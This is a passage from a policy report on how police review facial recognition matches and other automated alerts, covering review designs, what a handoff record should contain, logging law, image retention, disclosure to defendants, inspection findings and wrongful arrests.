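Their account helps explain why the officers near London Bridge kept questioning Shaun Thompson after they began to doubt the match. They had approached him as a possible suspect, which left him to show that he wasn't one. In a 2025 paper that Computer Weekly also describes, Yeung and Li argue that an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion, so a person approached because of one has no duty to answer, but an officer who has just received an alert may treat silence as suspicious.

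Research of this kind is useful for describing how suspicion develops, but it can't show how many stops would have ended differently without the alert. Fussey, Murray and a colleague, Amy Stevens, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that police should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, staff depart from a tool's advice. Such monitoring would provide some of the missing numbers.

The arrest of Angela Lipps shows that officers can defer to software even when they have plenty of time to check its results. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how police arrested her at her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs taken from the internet. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the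 fraud. She stayed in jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges.

Vagle connects such cases to "cognitive surrender", which means letting a machine's answer replace one's own reasoning. That may have happened here, but the public record is limited. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, and Vagle notes that it isn't clear how much they did to corroborate the match. Each agency may also have assumed that the other had checked, as the officers did with Denise Green's number plate.

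### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
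3. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this.
4. The requirement still makes the algorithm seem safe, so governments adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have to fix or reject.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green concludes that human oversight gives a false sense of security. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports any human review they propose. The public should then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

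In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a machine's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Control over a complex system is spread among its designers, managers and operators, but blame tends to fall on the person closest to the accident, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

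The principal of Kenwood High School could easily end up in that position, because she missed a cancellation that was easy to miss in an alert system she hadn't designed. Sergeant Kim was not a crumple zone, since he had time to read Green's whole number plate at the red light and nothing prevented him. The fair test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to make a better decision.

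Some British evidence supports Ben Green's fourth premise. In the Bridges case, South Wales Police relied on its "human failsafe" instead of testing its software for bias. The Home Office also pointed to human review when tests found bias in its search algorithm, but it bought a replacement as well, so a promise of review doesn't always stop a government from fixing the tool.

The third premise is too broad. Reviewers in the London trials prevented up to 16 wrongful stops. Most of the experiments tested members of the public, who often had only a few seconds per face, and specialists do much better. An officer in the street can also ask for a name or look at a document, which participants in experiments with photographs can't do. A narrower version of Green's conclusion still holds, which is that a police force shouldn't count human review as a safeguard until it has evidence about its own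 reviewers.

### When people and software do better together

The best reply to Green is that people and software together sometimes outperform either alone. Phillips and colleagues averaged each examiner's rating of a pair with the best algorithm's score. The median result was perfect, compared with 0.93 for examiners alone and 0.96 for the algorithm alone. Combining one examiner with the algorithm also worked better than combining two examiners.

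Averaging several people's ratings also improved accuracy. The median score was perfect for groups of four examiners or three super-recognisers. Averaging ten students' ratings gave only 0.88, so a group of weak reviewers can't replace one good examiner. The test had only 20 pairs, so even a team with a perfect score could still make mistakes.

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, by comparison, people saw the system's answer and then decided. They scored higher than they did unaided but well below the system's 92.3%, because they rejected some of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, the algorithm made no errors and no participant matched it, although they knew it was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

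The examiners in the 2018 study never saw the algorithm's scores, and a formula combined the two judgements afterwards. The examiners were also much better than ordinary volunteers, and the algorithm was weaker than today's. Averaging a poor reviewer's judgement with an excellent algorithm's could make the result worse than the algorithm's alone.

Police can't copy this method exactly for live alerts, because the reviewer sees only faces that the software has already scored highly. An average would therefore be biased towards a match. A reviewer who disagrees needs the power to stop the alert, whatever the combined score.

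### Which review designs have evidence behind them?

Nobody has tested most of these designs on police reviewing real alerts, so a force has to judge how well the laboratory results apply to its own work.

| Design | Evidence | Use for live alerts | Use for stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained examiners, or super-recognisers whom the force has tested | Good: several studies found large advantages | Possible, but they would have seconds, not months | Strong case |
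| Averaging separate ratings | Good on one small, difficult test | Too slow for most stops | Strong case in serious investigations |
| Blind second review | Indirect: knowing an earlier answer sways people | Practical if both review at once | Strong case |
| Hiding criminal records during the comparison | One experiment, with inattentive participants | Easy, if officers get safety warnings before an approach | Strong case, at almost no cost |
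| Hiding scores | Mixed | Weak case for hiding them permanently | Hide them until the reviewer has answered |

Blind review of live alerts needs extra staff but hardly any extra time. Two operators could see the same alert on separate screens and each press "same" or "different" without seeing the other's choice. If they disagreed, the engagement officer would know the match was doubtful before approaching anyone. At 11 alerts per deployment, the second operator would have time for other duties.

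For stored images, a force has time to use its best examiners. One who knows nothing about the candidates could make the comparison, and a second could repeat it blind. The force would release names and records only after both had answered. This would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them, because some strangers look almost identical in a poor photograph. If Angela Lipps looked enough like the woman in North Dakota, two good examiners might also have accepted the match. Detectives could still have cleared her by finding out where she was on the day of the fraud.

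## What should a handoff record contain?

A handoff record should let someone who wasn't there work out what the system reported, what each person saw and decided, and what happened next. Software can fill in most of this automatically, so a reviewer usually only has to add a decision and a short reason. The law requires much less. EU rules will require facial recognition systems to log who checked a match but not what they concluded, and since August 2025 British police no longer have to log why staff looked at someone's data.

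### What people use the record for

Someone reconstructing a single decision needs the images the reviewer compared and anything else on the screen, such as a criminal record that could have swayed the reviewer. They also need the threshold and software version, because an update can change how the system scores the same face. DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP advise police to obtain test results for the version they buy, not for an earlier or adjusted one. Those results help later only if the force knows which version raised each alert.

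In court, the record can help either side. A defence lawyer may discover that a reviewer had doubts or that the software also proposed other people. An officer accused of an unlawful arrest may be able to prove that a colleague told her both reviewers had accepted the match. English courts consider what was in the arresting officer's own mind, so the record should keep the exact message she received.

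A force looking for patterns needs many records in the same format. Suppose a system raises two false alerts in a month, and both involve the same photograph on a watchlist of 9,700. If every photograph were equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance of that would be about one in 9,700. The force should suspect the photograph, but it will notice the repeat only if each record identifies the watchlist photograph involved.

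Finally, the record should list who has acknowledged a correction, so that staff know whom they still need to tell. At Kenwood High School, such a list would have shown the reviewers that the principal hadn't acknowledged the cancellation.

These uses call for the following fields:

- *What the system produced:* the software version, threshold, camera image, watchlist image or full list of candidates, and score.
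- *What the reviewer did:* their identity, what was on their screen, when they opened the alert, when they decided, the decision and the reason. A second reviewer gets a separate entry.
- *What they passed on:* the message (including any checks still to be done), who received it and when each person acknowledged it.
- *What followed:* the action police took, the outcome, and any correction, with its own list of recipients and acknowledgements.

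The evidence in the first group differs for other systems. A gunshot record needs the audio recording, the number of sensors that detected the sound and the software's original label, even if a reviewer changed it. A number plate record needs the photograph, the characters the software read and the date of the hot-list entry.

### Why log the alerts that reviewers dismiss?

A force needs records of dismissed alerts to calculate its pass rate, the share of false alerts that reviewers let through. Suppose its records show six conversations with people whom the software wrongly flagged. Reviewers let through 100% of the false alerts if those were the only ones, but 10% if they also dismissed 54 others. A force that logs only the alerts it acted on can't tell how well its reviewers catch false alerts.

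Dismissed alerts are also the only place to look for wanted people whom reviewers let go by mistake. A colleague who compares the images again may find that some of the 54 dismissed alerts were correct. If the software wrongly flags one group more often than others, the record of stops might not show it because reviewers caught most of the errors. The force would then have no warning that tired or new reviewers might let more of those errors through.

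### Evidence from hospitals

The best evidence that a structured message prevents mistakes comes from medicine. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals. The doctors learned to cover five points at each change of shift, known as I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. For the synthesis, the doctor taking over repeats the main points and asks questions.

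The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient, hardly longer than before.

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. But harm that doctors couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or in record-keeping less likely. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The doctors also had workshops, role-play and feedback from senior staff who observed them, so a police force that only introduced a new form shouldn't expect a similar result.

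There are bigger obstacles to using I-PASS for police alerts. Two and a half minutes is several times longer than an officer has before a person flagged by a camera walks out of reach. Both doctors work on the same ward and can check the patient again an hour later, whereas a gunshot alert may pass from a company to a control room to a patrol car. The doctors also know who the patient is, while police are often still trying to identify the person.

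Two of the five points should still transfer well. The contingency plan tells the officer what to do if the match looks wrong, and repeating the message back takes about five seconds over a radio. The full structure would suit slower handoffs, such as an analyst passing a facial recognition result to a detective.

### A worked example

The record below is a fictional example. It describes a false alert at a railway station, where two reviewers judge each match separately.

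| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, threshold 0.64 |
| Alert | No. 7, raised at 14:03:10, score 0.66 |
| Images | Camera image 7A; watchlist image 7B, a custody photograph taken six years earlier |
| On reviewers' screens | Both images; score and suspected offence hidden until each reviewer answered |
| Operator 118 | Opened 14:03:13; decided 14:03:16: "same person". Reason: "eyes and nose alike" |
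| Reviewer 204 | Opened 14:03:13; decided 14:03:22: "different person". Reason: "left ear differs" |
| Message to Officer 331 | 14:03:26: "Possible match, robbery. Reviewers disagree. Ask his name, and end the stop if his ID differs." |
| Acknowledgement | 14:03:31: officer repeats "reviewers disagree, name only"; opens images at 14:03:33 |
| Action | Officer approaches at 14:03:42; man shows driving licence at 14:05:20 and leaves at 14:06:05 |
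| Outcome | 14:07:30: confirmed false alert |
| Correction | 14:08:10: "Alert 7 false, do not stop" sent to four officers; all acknowledge by 14:08:40 |
| Later entry | 15:42:00: Operator 118 adds "hood partly covered face" |

An auditor could infer that the operator had the images open for three seconds and the other reviewer for nine. The officer knew about the disagreement and opened the images before she approached. The stop lasted 2 minutes 23 seconds. That included 45 seconds after the man produced his licence, which is a reasonable time to read it and apologise. The correction reached everyone on the list, so no colleague should have stopped him again further along the concourse.

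The auditor couldn't tell whether the operator looked at the faces properly in those three seconds, or whether "eyes and nose alike" was the real reason for the decision. The auditor also couldn't tell from the timestamps how the officer spoke to the man or whether the man felt free to leave. One false alert isn't enough to show that the operator is careless or that the software is biased. The auditor would need to see the operator's other decisions and many more of the software's alerts.

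The note about the hood is particularly hard to trust because it was added more than an hour and a half after the decision, when the operator already knew the match was wrong. It may still be true, and the auditor could check it against image 7A if the force has kept the image.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the wording of the EU AI Act's logging rule. A remote biometric identification system must be able to log at least:

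- the start and end of each use
- the database it searched
- the input data, such as a face image, for which the search led to a match
- the people who verified the result under the two-person rule.

The list leaves out what those people decided. If two officers checked a match and one rejected it, a log could meet this minimum by naming both officers without mentioning the rejection. The names may also be missing where a country has exempted its police from the two-person rule, because the requirement to record them refers to that rule. But if "match" means whatever the software treats as one, the log must include the images behind dismissed alerts, which is a strength.

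Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the police and other users. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Article 26 also requires police to document each retrospective search in the relevant case file. These duties share the delayed start date of December 2027.

British law concentrates on access to data. The ICO's *What is logging?* describes a log as a record of the "who, what and when" of an action. Police must log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. For consultation and disclosure, the log must include the date, the time and, so far as possible, the person responsible, and for disclosure it must also identify the recipient where possible. In the example, the log would show that Operator 118 opened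 the images and that Officer 331 received them, but not that one reviewer thought they showed different people.

Until 2025, police also had to log a justification for consulting or disclosing data. The government removed that duty because someone misusing a police database is unlikely to type an honest reason, and because many police systems can't easily capture one. Both points are fair, but the first is about catching dishonest staff. Most reviewers who accept a wrong match are honest, and a colleague can check a reason such as "left ear differs" against the picture. Forces can still record reasons, and they should do so for decisions about alerts.

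The law also restricts what police can do with these logs. The ICO's *What can we use logs for?* lists four permitted purposes: verifying that data use was lawful, self-monitoring (including internal discipline), keeping data secure, and criminal proceedings. The list doesn't include civil claims by people whom officers wrongly stopped, although the first purpose might cover part of such a claim. A force that keeps its handoff record as an ordinary operational document, separate from the statutory log, should face fewer of these restrictions.

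College of Policing guidance also defines a record for the whole deployment, which covers the location, times, legal basis, watchlist, resources, statistics, outcomes and problems. This record would help someone decide whether the force should have set up its cameras at the station that day, but it wouldn't help much with alert 7, which might only be counted in a total of 11 alerts.

British Transport Police comes much closer. Its operator must log every alert, its software records whether the reviewer decided to engage, and the system keeps an audit of every user action. A central register separates true alerts from false ones, with the person's perceived age range, sex and race, and gives the number of engagements and their results. Engineers also record how they calibrate the system before and during a deployment.

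| Field | EU AI Act, Article 12(3) | UK logging law | College of Policing deployment record | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No | No | Not listed | Yes, for each deployment |
| Images | Input image that led to a match | No | No | Kept for up to 24 hours for review |
| Reviewer's identity | Yes, under the two-person rule | Yes, so far as possible | No | In the audit of user actions |
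| Decision | No | No | Totals at most | Yes |
| Reason for the decision | No | No | No | Not specified |
| Outcome | No | No | Yes, for the deployment | Officer reports it to the operator; totals go in the register |

The railway force's policy doesn't list what the operator's log must contain, which is its main gap. The force also spreads its information across several documents, including the operator's log, the system audit, the engineers' report and the register. If each alert had one number that was used in all of them, an auditor could reconstruct the sequence of events.

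### How long should police keep the images?

British Transport Police generally deletes the biometric data behind an alert within 24 hours of a deployment, but allows up to 31 days for the debrief. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), which covers the Home Office's use of the cameras at ports, similarly requires staff to delete all personal data from an alert within 24 hours, while the deployment record is typically due within 31 days. At a debrief on day 20, a commander might learn that an operator accepted a false match in three seconds, but couldn't look at the faces to judge how obvious the mistake was.

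There are good reasons to delete the images quickly. People the software wrongly flags have done nothing to justify being in a police file. If a reviewer dismisses the alert, the person flagged doesn't know it happened and so can't object. Police could also be tempted to use images kept for audit in later investigations.

The railway policy lets police keep personal data beyond the 24-hour limit under data protection law, the rules on managing police information or the law on evidence in criminal investigations, or for a complaint or misconduct inquiry. They can keep the cameras' ordinary video for 31 days, or longer for the same reasons or for an approved testing programme. The system's log, without the biometric data, is kept for the longer periods that apply to police information.

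These exceptions are more likely to preserve images from correct alerts than from mistaken ones. When a correct alert leads to an arrest, the images may become evidence and stay on file. When officers stop the wrong man and let him go, there may be no case that requires the images, so the force deletes them unless he complains in time. People generally have a year to bring a human rights claim in the UK, but someone stopped on a Monday could reach a lawyer on Thursday and find that the images had already been deleted.

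The policy is also unclear about how long police can keep photographs. Its glossary counts the numerical template that the software makes from a face as biometric data, but not the photograph. On that reading, police could delete the template and keep the photograph for longer. But another passage allows the force to keep alerts for up to 24 hours for review, which suggests that the photographs are deleted too. An auditor doesn't need the template to check a human comparison, so the force could delete all templates immediately and set a separate rule for photographs.

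Several compromises are available:

- *Review the same day.* At 11 alerts per deployment, a colleague who spent a minute on each could finish in 11 minutes, before any images had to go.
- *Keep false alerts under seal.* An independent auditor could hold the images for a fixed period, with investigators barred from searching them.
- *Hold the images after a difficult stop.* The system could suspend deletion whenever officers used force, detained someone or continued after a document contradicted the match.
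- *Keep anonymised details.* Immigration Enforcement says it will look to retain demographic data about false alerts so that it can investigate bias.

Same-day review is the best starting point because it needs no extra data retention. It would catch most errors of judgement, including matches that reviewers had wrongly dismissed, though it wouldn't help someone who complained a month later.

Sealing the false alerts would affect very few people, since London had only ten in 2024–25. But eight of the ten were black, so the images kept to detect unfairness would mostly show black people whom the system had wrongly flagged. The force should ask the people it has spoken to whether they want it to keep their images, and set a short retention limit for images of the others.

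Anonymised details raise fewer privacy concerns, but they can't settle a dispute about one decision. An entry reading "man, 20s, black, false alert" could help reveal a pattern after a few years, but nobody could use it to decide whether Operator 118 had been looking at a man in a hood. The details may not be fully anonymous if they include an exact time and the station still has its video.

If the log gives the exact time of the alert and the custody photograph's reference number, an auditor could find the face on the ordinary video and retrieve the original photograph, even after the force had deleted the alert and the watchlist. This check is possible only until the video is deleted too, which may happen on the last day permitted for the debrief. Holding every debrief within a week would leave time for the check.

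### How a complete log can still mislead

The reasons given in a handoff record can be too vague to audit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that police made on Flock Safety's number-plate network between December 2024 and October 2025. Users must enter a reason for each search, but many typed only a word such as "investigation", which doesn't show an auditor whether the search was proper. Officers started these searches themselves, but a reviewer who has to justify each decision on an alert could just as easily type "match" every time.

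In May 2025, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car across more than 83,000 cameras and gave as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety, but documents released later described a death investigation, and deputies had discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her. The entry attracted national attention, and outsiders could question the search because the reason was specific. Other officers may have learned from this to write only "investigation", so an audit should treat an uninformative reason as a fault in itself.

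For live alerts, buttons for features such as the ears, jaw or hairline, with space for a few words, would be quicker than typing a full explanation. Some reviewers will press the same button every time, but a supervisor can easily spot that in a few hundred records. To notice the same habit in free text, the supervisor would have to read hundreds of entries.

The company that runs the software often also runs the log. Police and other bodies consulted on the ICO's logging guidance named limited funding, outdated systems and supplier constraints as practical obstacles (ICO, 2025). They also asked whether the law would accept manual logs. The ICO limited its guidance to automated systems and said it would consider further clarification if it saw a need.

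A force has most influence over its supplier before it signs the contract, so it should require at that stage a complete copy of the log in a format that other software can read, access to the log after the contract ends, and notice of every software update. A police force supplies Immigration Enforcement's equipment and some of its staff, so the two organisations need to agree in advance who will keep the operator's entries and who will answer a request for them.

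The ICO's *What are the security considerations for logging?* tells forces to keep logs secure, especially if they may need them as evidence. Forces can make later changes to a handoff record detectable by using a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one and someone rewrites the entry for alert 7, its new hash won't match the one stored in the entry for alert 8.

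An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash to hide the change. To prevent this, the force could send the latest hash to an outside body at the end of each day. The outside body wouldn't receive any names or images, but it could later check whether the entries logged up to that point had changed. Hashing can't reveal that an entry was false when somebody first wrote it.

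If an operator explains her decision after learning that the match was wrong, she may sincerely remember having had more doubts or better reasons than she did. British Transport Police's engagement officers report the outcome to the operator, who also keeps the log of alerts, and the policy doesn't require the operator to write a reason first. The software could require a decision and a reason before it sends the message to the officer, then lock both. Later comments, like the note about the hood, would go in a separate field with their own timestamps.

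**Reports drafted by AI.** Some police departments use software that turns body-camera audio into a draft report. The draft may give a sensible reason for a stop that the officer never considered, and reading it may lead her to believe the reason was hers. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments to have policies on AI-drafted reports. A report written partly or wholly with AI must say so and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed it and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with an audit trail that identifies the user and the recordings used for the draft.

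Keeping the draft is the most useful part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in 2025 that Axon, a large supplier of police equipment, had designed its Draft One software not to save the original, so nobody could later compare the program's words with the officer's. With both versions, a lawyer can see what the officer changed. If she changed nothing, the draft may have been accurate, or she may have signed it without reading carefully. Her signature, like a reviewer's click on "confirm", can't settle which. A reason she entered before the stop would be better evidence of her thinking.

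### Getting the record to the defence

A good record does little for a defendant whose lawyer can't see it. In 2019, a man robbed a phone shop in Hudson County, New Jersey, at gunpoint. Facial recognition software matched surveillance footage to an old police photograph of Francisco Arteaga, who said he had never been to the state. Police had little other evidence. A trial judge refused Arteaga's request for details of the search, but the appeal court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* (Mawla, 2023) and granted all 13 items he had asked for, including the software's source code.

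Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they couldn't supply the details, largely because the match had come from another state. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial. The ruling gave him a right to the information, but New Jersey's prosecutors couldn't provide records that someone else had kept or that no one had kept.

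New Jersey's Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that judges shouldn't apply the 13 items as a checklist. The state had to identify the facial recognition tools it used and explain how it used them, which the court called the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. Disclosure of the source code could wait until the defence had learned enough to say whether it needed the code. That order seems sensible, because a lawyer will usually learn more from the list of candidates and the operator's notes than from the code.

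The Miles case is a strong argument for better records. Police were investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who hadn't seen the shooting recognised a man in nearby footage and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the man's profile picture through facial recognition and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles, although the search had also returned other people. Prosecutors later handed over results from what appear to be two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one, while five pictures of him filled the first five places in the other.

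Nobody has explained the difference between the two searches. The officer may have used a better picture the second time or searched a different database. The State Police found "no record" of a request connected with the case, and the public defender's office told the court that it was very unclear where the results had come from. A proper record would list the system, database, uploaded image, operator and time for each search.

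The court rejected prosecutors' argument that the search was irrelevant because they wouldn't use it at trial and the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. Details of the search might help Miles challenge the witnesses who later identified him in videos, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. Police should save the whole candidate list, with ranks and scores, because a record of only the winning candidate wouldn't help him point to someone else. A force that asks another agency to run a search should require this record with the result, while the other agency still has it.

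Disclosure in a criminal case helps only people who are charged. Lesley (2026) welcomes the Miles ruling, but her subtitle to *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* is "What About the Rest of Us?" Someone stopped by mistake and released has no trial in which to demand the record, and in Britain the force may delete the images the next day. British Transport Police already offers information to people its officers approach. Adding the alert number and the deletion deadline would let those people request the record while it still exists.

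## Do police forces follow their own handoff rules?

Some police officers skip checks that their own forces require, and others don't know the checks exist. In November 2026, inspectors in Britain reported that some investigators had treated face matches as evidence. Six days later, inspectors in New York reported that supervisors had not reviewed about a third of one police division's searches. Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed, because police records often don't show which arrests began with a match.

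### Investigators who took a match for evidence

When the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the algorithm that searches the Police National Database, police chiefs relied on their procedures to contain it. The Home Office wrote at the time that policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public". The Home Office still asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to look into this with help from the Forensic Science Regulator.

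HMICFRS published its findings on 11 November 2026. Its inspectors examined only searches of stored images, by police forces and the National Crime Agency. Police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). So in about 216,000 searches, somebody had to decide whether any of the faces belonged to the right person.

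Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, quotes the main findings:

- Some investigators "didn't know" that a result was intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it.
- Some didn't always make enough of those enquiries.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

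The first finding is the most worrying, because investigators can't follow a rule they have never heard of. It is also the easiest to fix. The Metropolitan Police's own search system sends every investigator a standard warning that the match is not an expert comparison, and every force could attach the same warning to results from the national database.

Inspectors also found that some users made mistakes before the search, such as uploading blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. If an officer uploads a still of a thief standing beside another customer, the software may correctly identify the customer. A reviewer who compares the customer's face with the matched photo will then correctly accept the match, and police will have the wrong suspect.

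The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so careless follow-up will harm them most. According to research that CaraComp cites, another algorithm, the best performer in March 2025, was 358 times as likely to produce a false match for a West African woman over 65 as for an Eastern European man between 35 and 50. Those two groups are extremes, and most comparisons would show a smaller gap.

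Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The High Court ruled against the practice in 2012. Computer Weekly reported that in 2023 Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated that the national database probably still held several million such images. The software can only suggest people whose photographs it holds, so each image that police wrongly keep exposes someone to the risk of a false match.

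The inspectors partly blamed the law, which they said had not kept up with the technology. A clearer law would help forces decide which safeguards the public needs, but it would do less for the investigators who didn't know that a match is only intelligence. That rule already existed, and nobody had taught it to them properly.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that police remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, who observed the London trials of live facial recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the inspectors had found investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value. The findings undermine the police chiefs' earlier confidence that existing practice protected the public, though they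 don't show that most investigators accept the computer's suggestions this readily.

### Live deployments and desk searches

In 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office began a series of audits of police forces that adopted facial recognition early, starting with South Wales and Gwent (ICO, 2025). The auditors were fairly positive about the human checks there, and found that trained staff oversaw the process so that software made no decisions on its own.

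The next audits covered Essex and Leicestershire. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports both good practice and areas for improvement. Before the auditors arrived, Essex had noticed a risk and paused its live cameras, as a good rule would require.

By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces. It found that they met expected standards in some areas but "compliance remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training, and staff who understood their roles. They also needed to record what personal information they used, where it came from and who they shared it with.

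Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for searches of stored images. The way police organise the work probably explains much of the difference. A live deployment has a commander, a start and end time, a small team and often a public register of results. Detectives search stored images all year round in many offices, and hardly anyone outside the investigation will notice if a detective accepts a match too readily.

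The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police followed on 20 November 2026. These audits test whether a force complies with data protection law, so they concentrate on training, records and lines of responsibility. A force could do well on all three even if its reviewers accepted half of the false matches they saw.

### New York's missing supervisors

New York City's Department of Investigation, which houses the inspector general for the police, reported on 17 November 2026 that the NYPD largely complied with the POST Act, a 2020 city law that requires the department to publish policies for its surveillance tools. But The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping for facial recognition.

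About a third of the searches run by the department's Intelligence Division went ahead without the supervisor's review that the policy requires. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700, but it appears to apply the division's percentage to another unit's total. The Facial Identification Section, which handles detectives' requests, carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025, and 8,700 is a third of that, so the one-third share is more reliable than the 8,700 count.

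A third may sound tolerable, since supervisors reviewed the other two-thirds. But the unreviewed searches could easily cause most of the errors. Suppose that an analyst, a colleague and a supervisor would each pass 10% of false matches, and that their mistakes are independent. All three together pass 0.1%, while the first two alone pass 1%. If supervisors skip a third of the searches, the overall pass rate is:

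(2/3 × 0.1%) + (1/3 × 1%) = 0.4%

That is four times the rate if every match were reviewed, and about 83% of the false matches that got through would come from the unreviewed third. The real effect is probably smaller, because New York's reviewers know one another's answers.

Poor records also make the finding harder to interpret, because an auditor may be unable to tell whether a supervisor never looked or looked and didn't log it. The department can't use that uncertainty as a defence, since it is responsible for keeping the log.

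New York police have also obtained results through other agencies, although the department is allowed to search only arrest and parole photographs. In one case, a city fire marshal ran a protester's picture through Clearview AI, which searches images taken from the internet. Police used the result to identify and arrest Zuhdi Ahmed, a student accused of throwing a rock, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. The matching photographs came from his high school formal, a school play and his graduation.

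If a policy covers only the department's own searches, detectives can use matches from searches run by others without following it. It would be better to apply the rules to any match a detective uses, whoever ran the search. Deputy Commissioner Gerber acknowledged at a city council hearing that officers had not always followed department policies perfectly (citymeetings.nyc, *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches*, 2025).

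### Arrests with no other evidence

The Washington Post published the broadest American investigation in January 2025. Its reporters found 23 police departments with detailed records of how they had used facial recognition. In 15 of them, across 12 states, officers had arrested people after a software match, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of those cases, the department's policy required corroboration. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

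The 15 departments make up 65% of the sample, but the national share may differ because the reporters could study only departments that kept detailed records and released them. Departments that do so might be more careful than average, in which case the national share would be higher. The count also doesn't show how often these 15 departments made such arrests, since a single case was enough to include a department.

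The Post identified eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Basic detective work, such as checking an alibi or comparing a suspect's build, could have cleared most of them. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

A 2022 city ordinance allowed police in New Orleans to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. They had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state facility for review, and later report the search to the city council. Officers bypassed this review from early 2023, when they also began receiving alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city. Its software compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent matches straight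 to an app on officers' phones.

The Post reported in May 2025 that these alerts had played a part in at least 34 arrests. Police had not included them in their reports to the council. The superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance.

The ordinance required a check when an officer submitted an image. With Project NOLA, no officer submitted anything, so nothing triggered the check. An officer who received an alert on the street might never have noticed that a step was missing. The city could have avoided this by requiring a trained examiner to approve any match before police act on it, however it reaches them.

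### Three wrongful arrests

**Robert Williams, Detroit.** In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality still from the shop's security video through facial recognition, and an examiner selected an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report to Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead and did not provide probable cause for an arrest.

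The software and the examiner had made an error, but the handoff was sound because the report explained how much weight to give the match. Detroit police then went wrong by putting Williams's picture in a photo line-up and showing it to a security contractor who had seen the video but had not been in the shop. She chose Williams, but this added almost no evidence because she was comparing his face with the same footage that the software had used.

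Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had checked where he was during the theft. Prosecutors dropped the case, and James Craig, then the police chief, blamed sloppy investigative work.

**Trevis Williams, New York.** The second case, which involves an unrelated man with the same surname, began with a report that a man had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan in early 2025. Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented Williams, describes what happened to the surveillance video:

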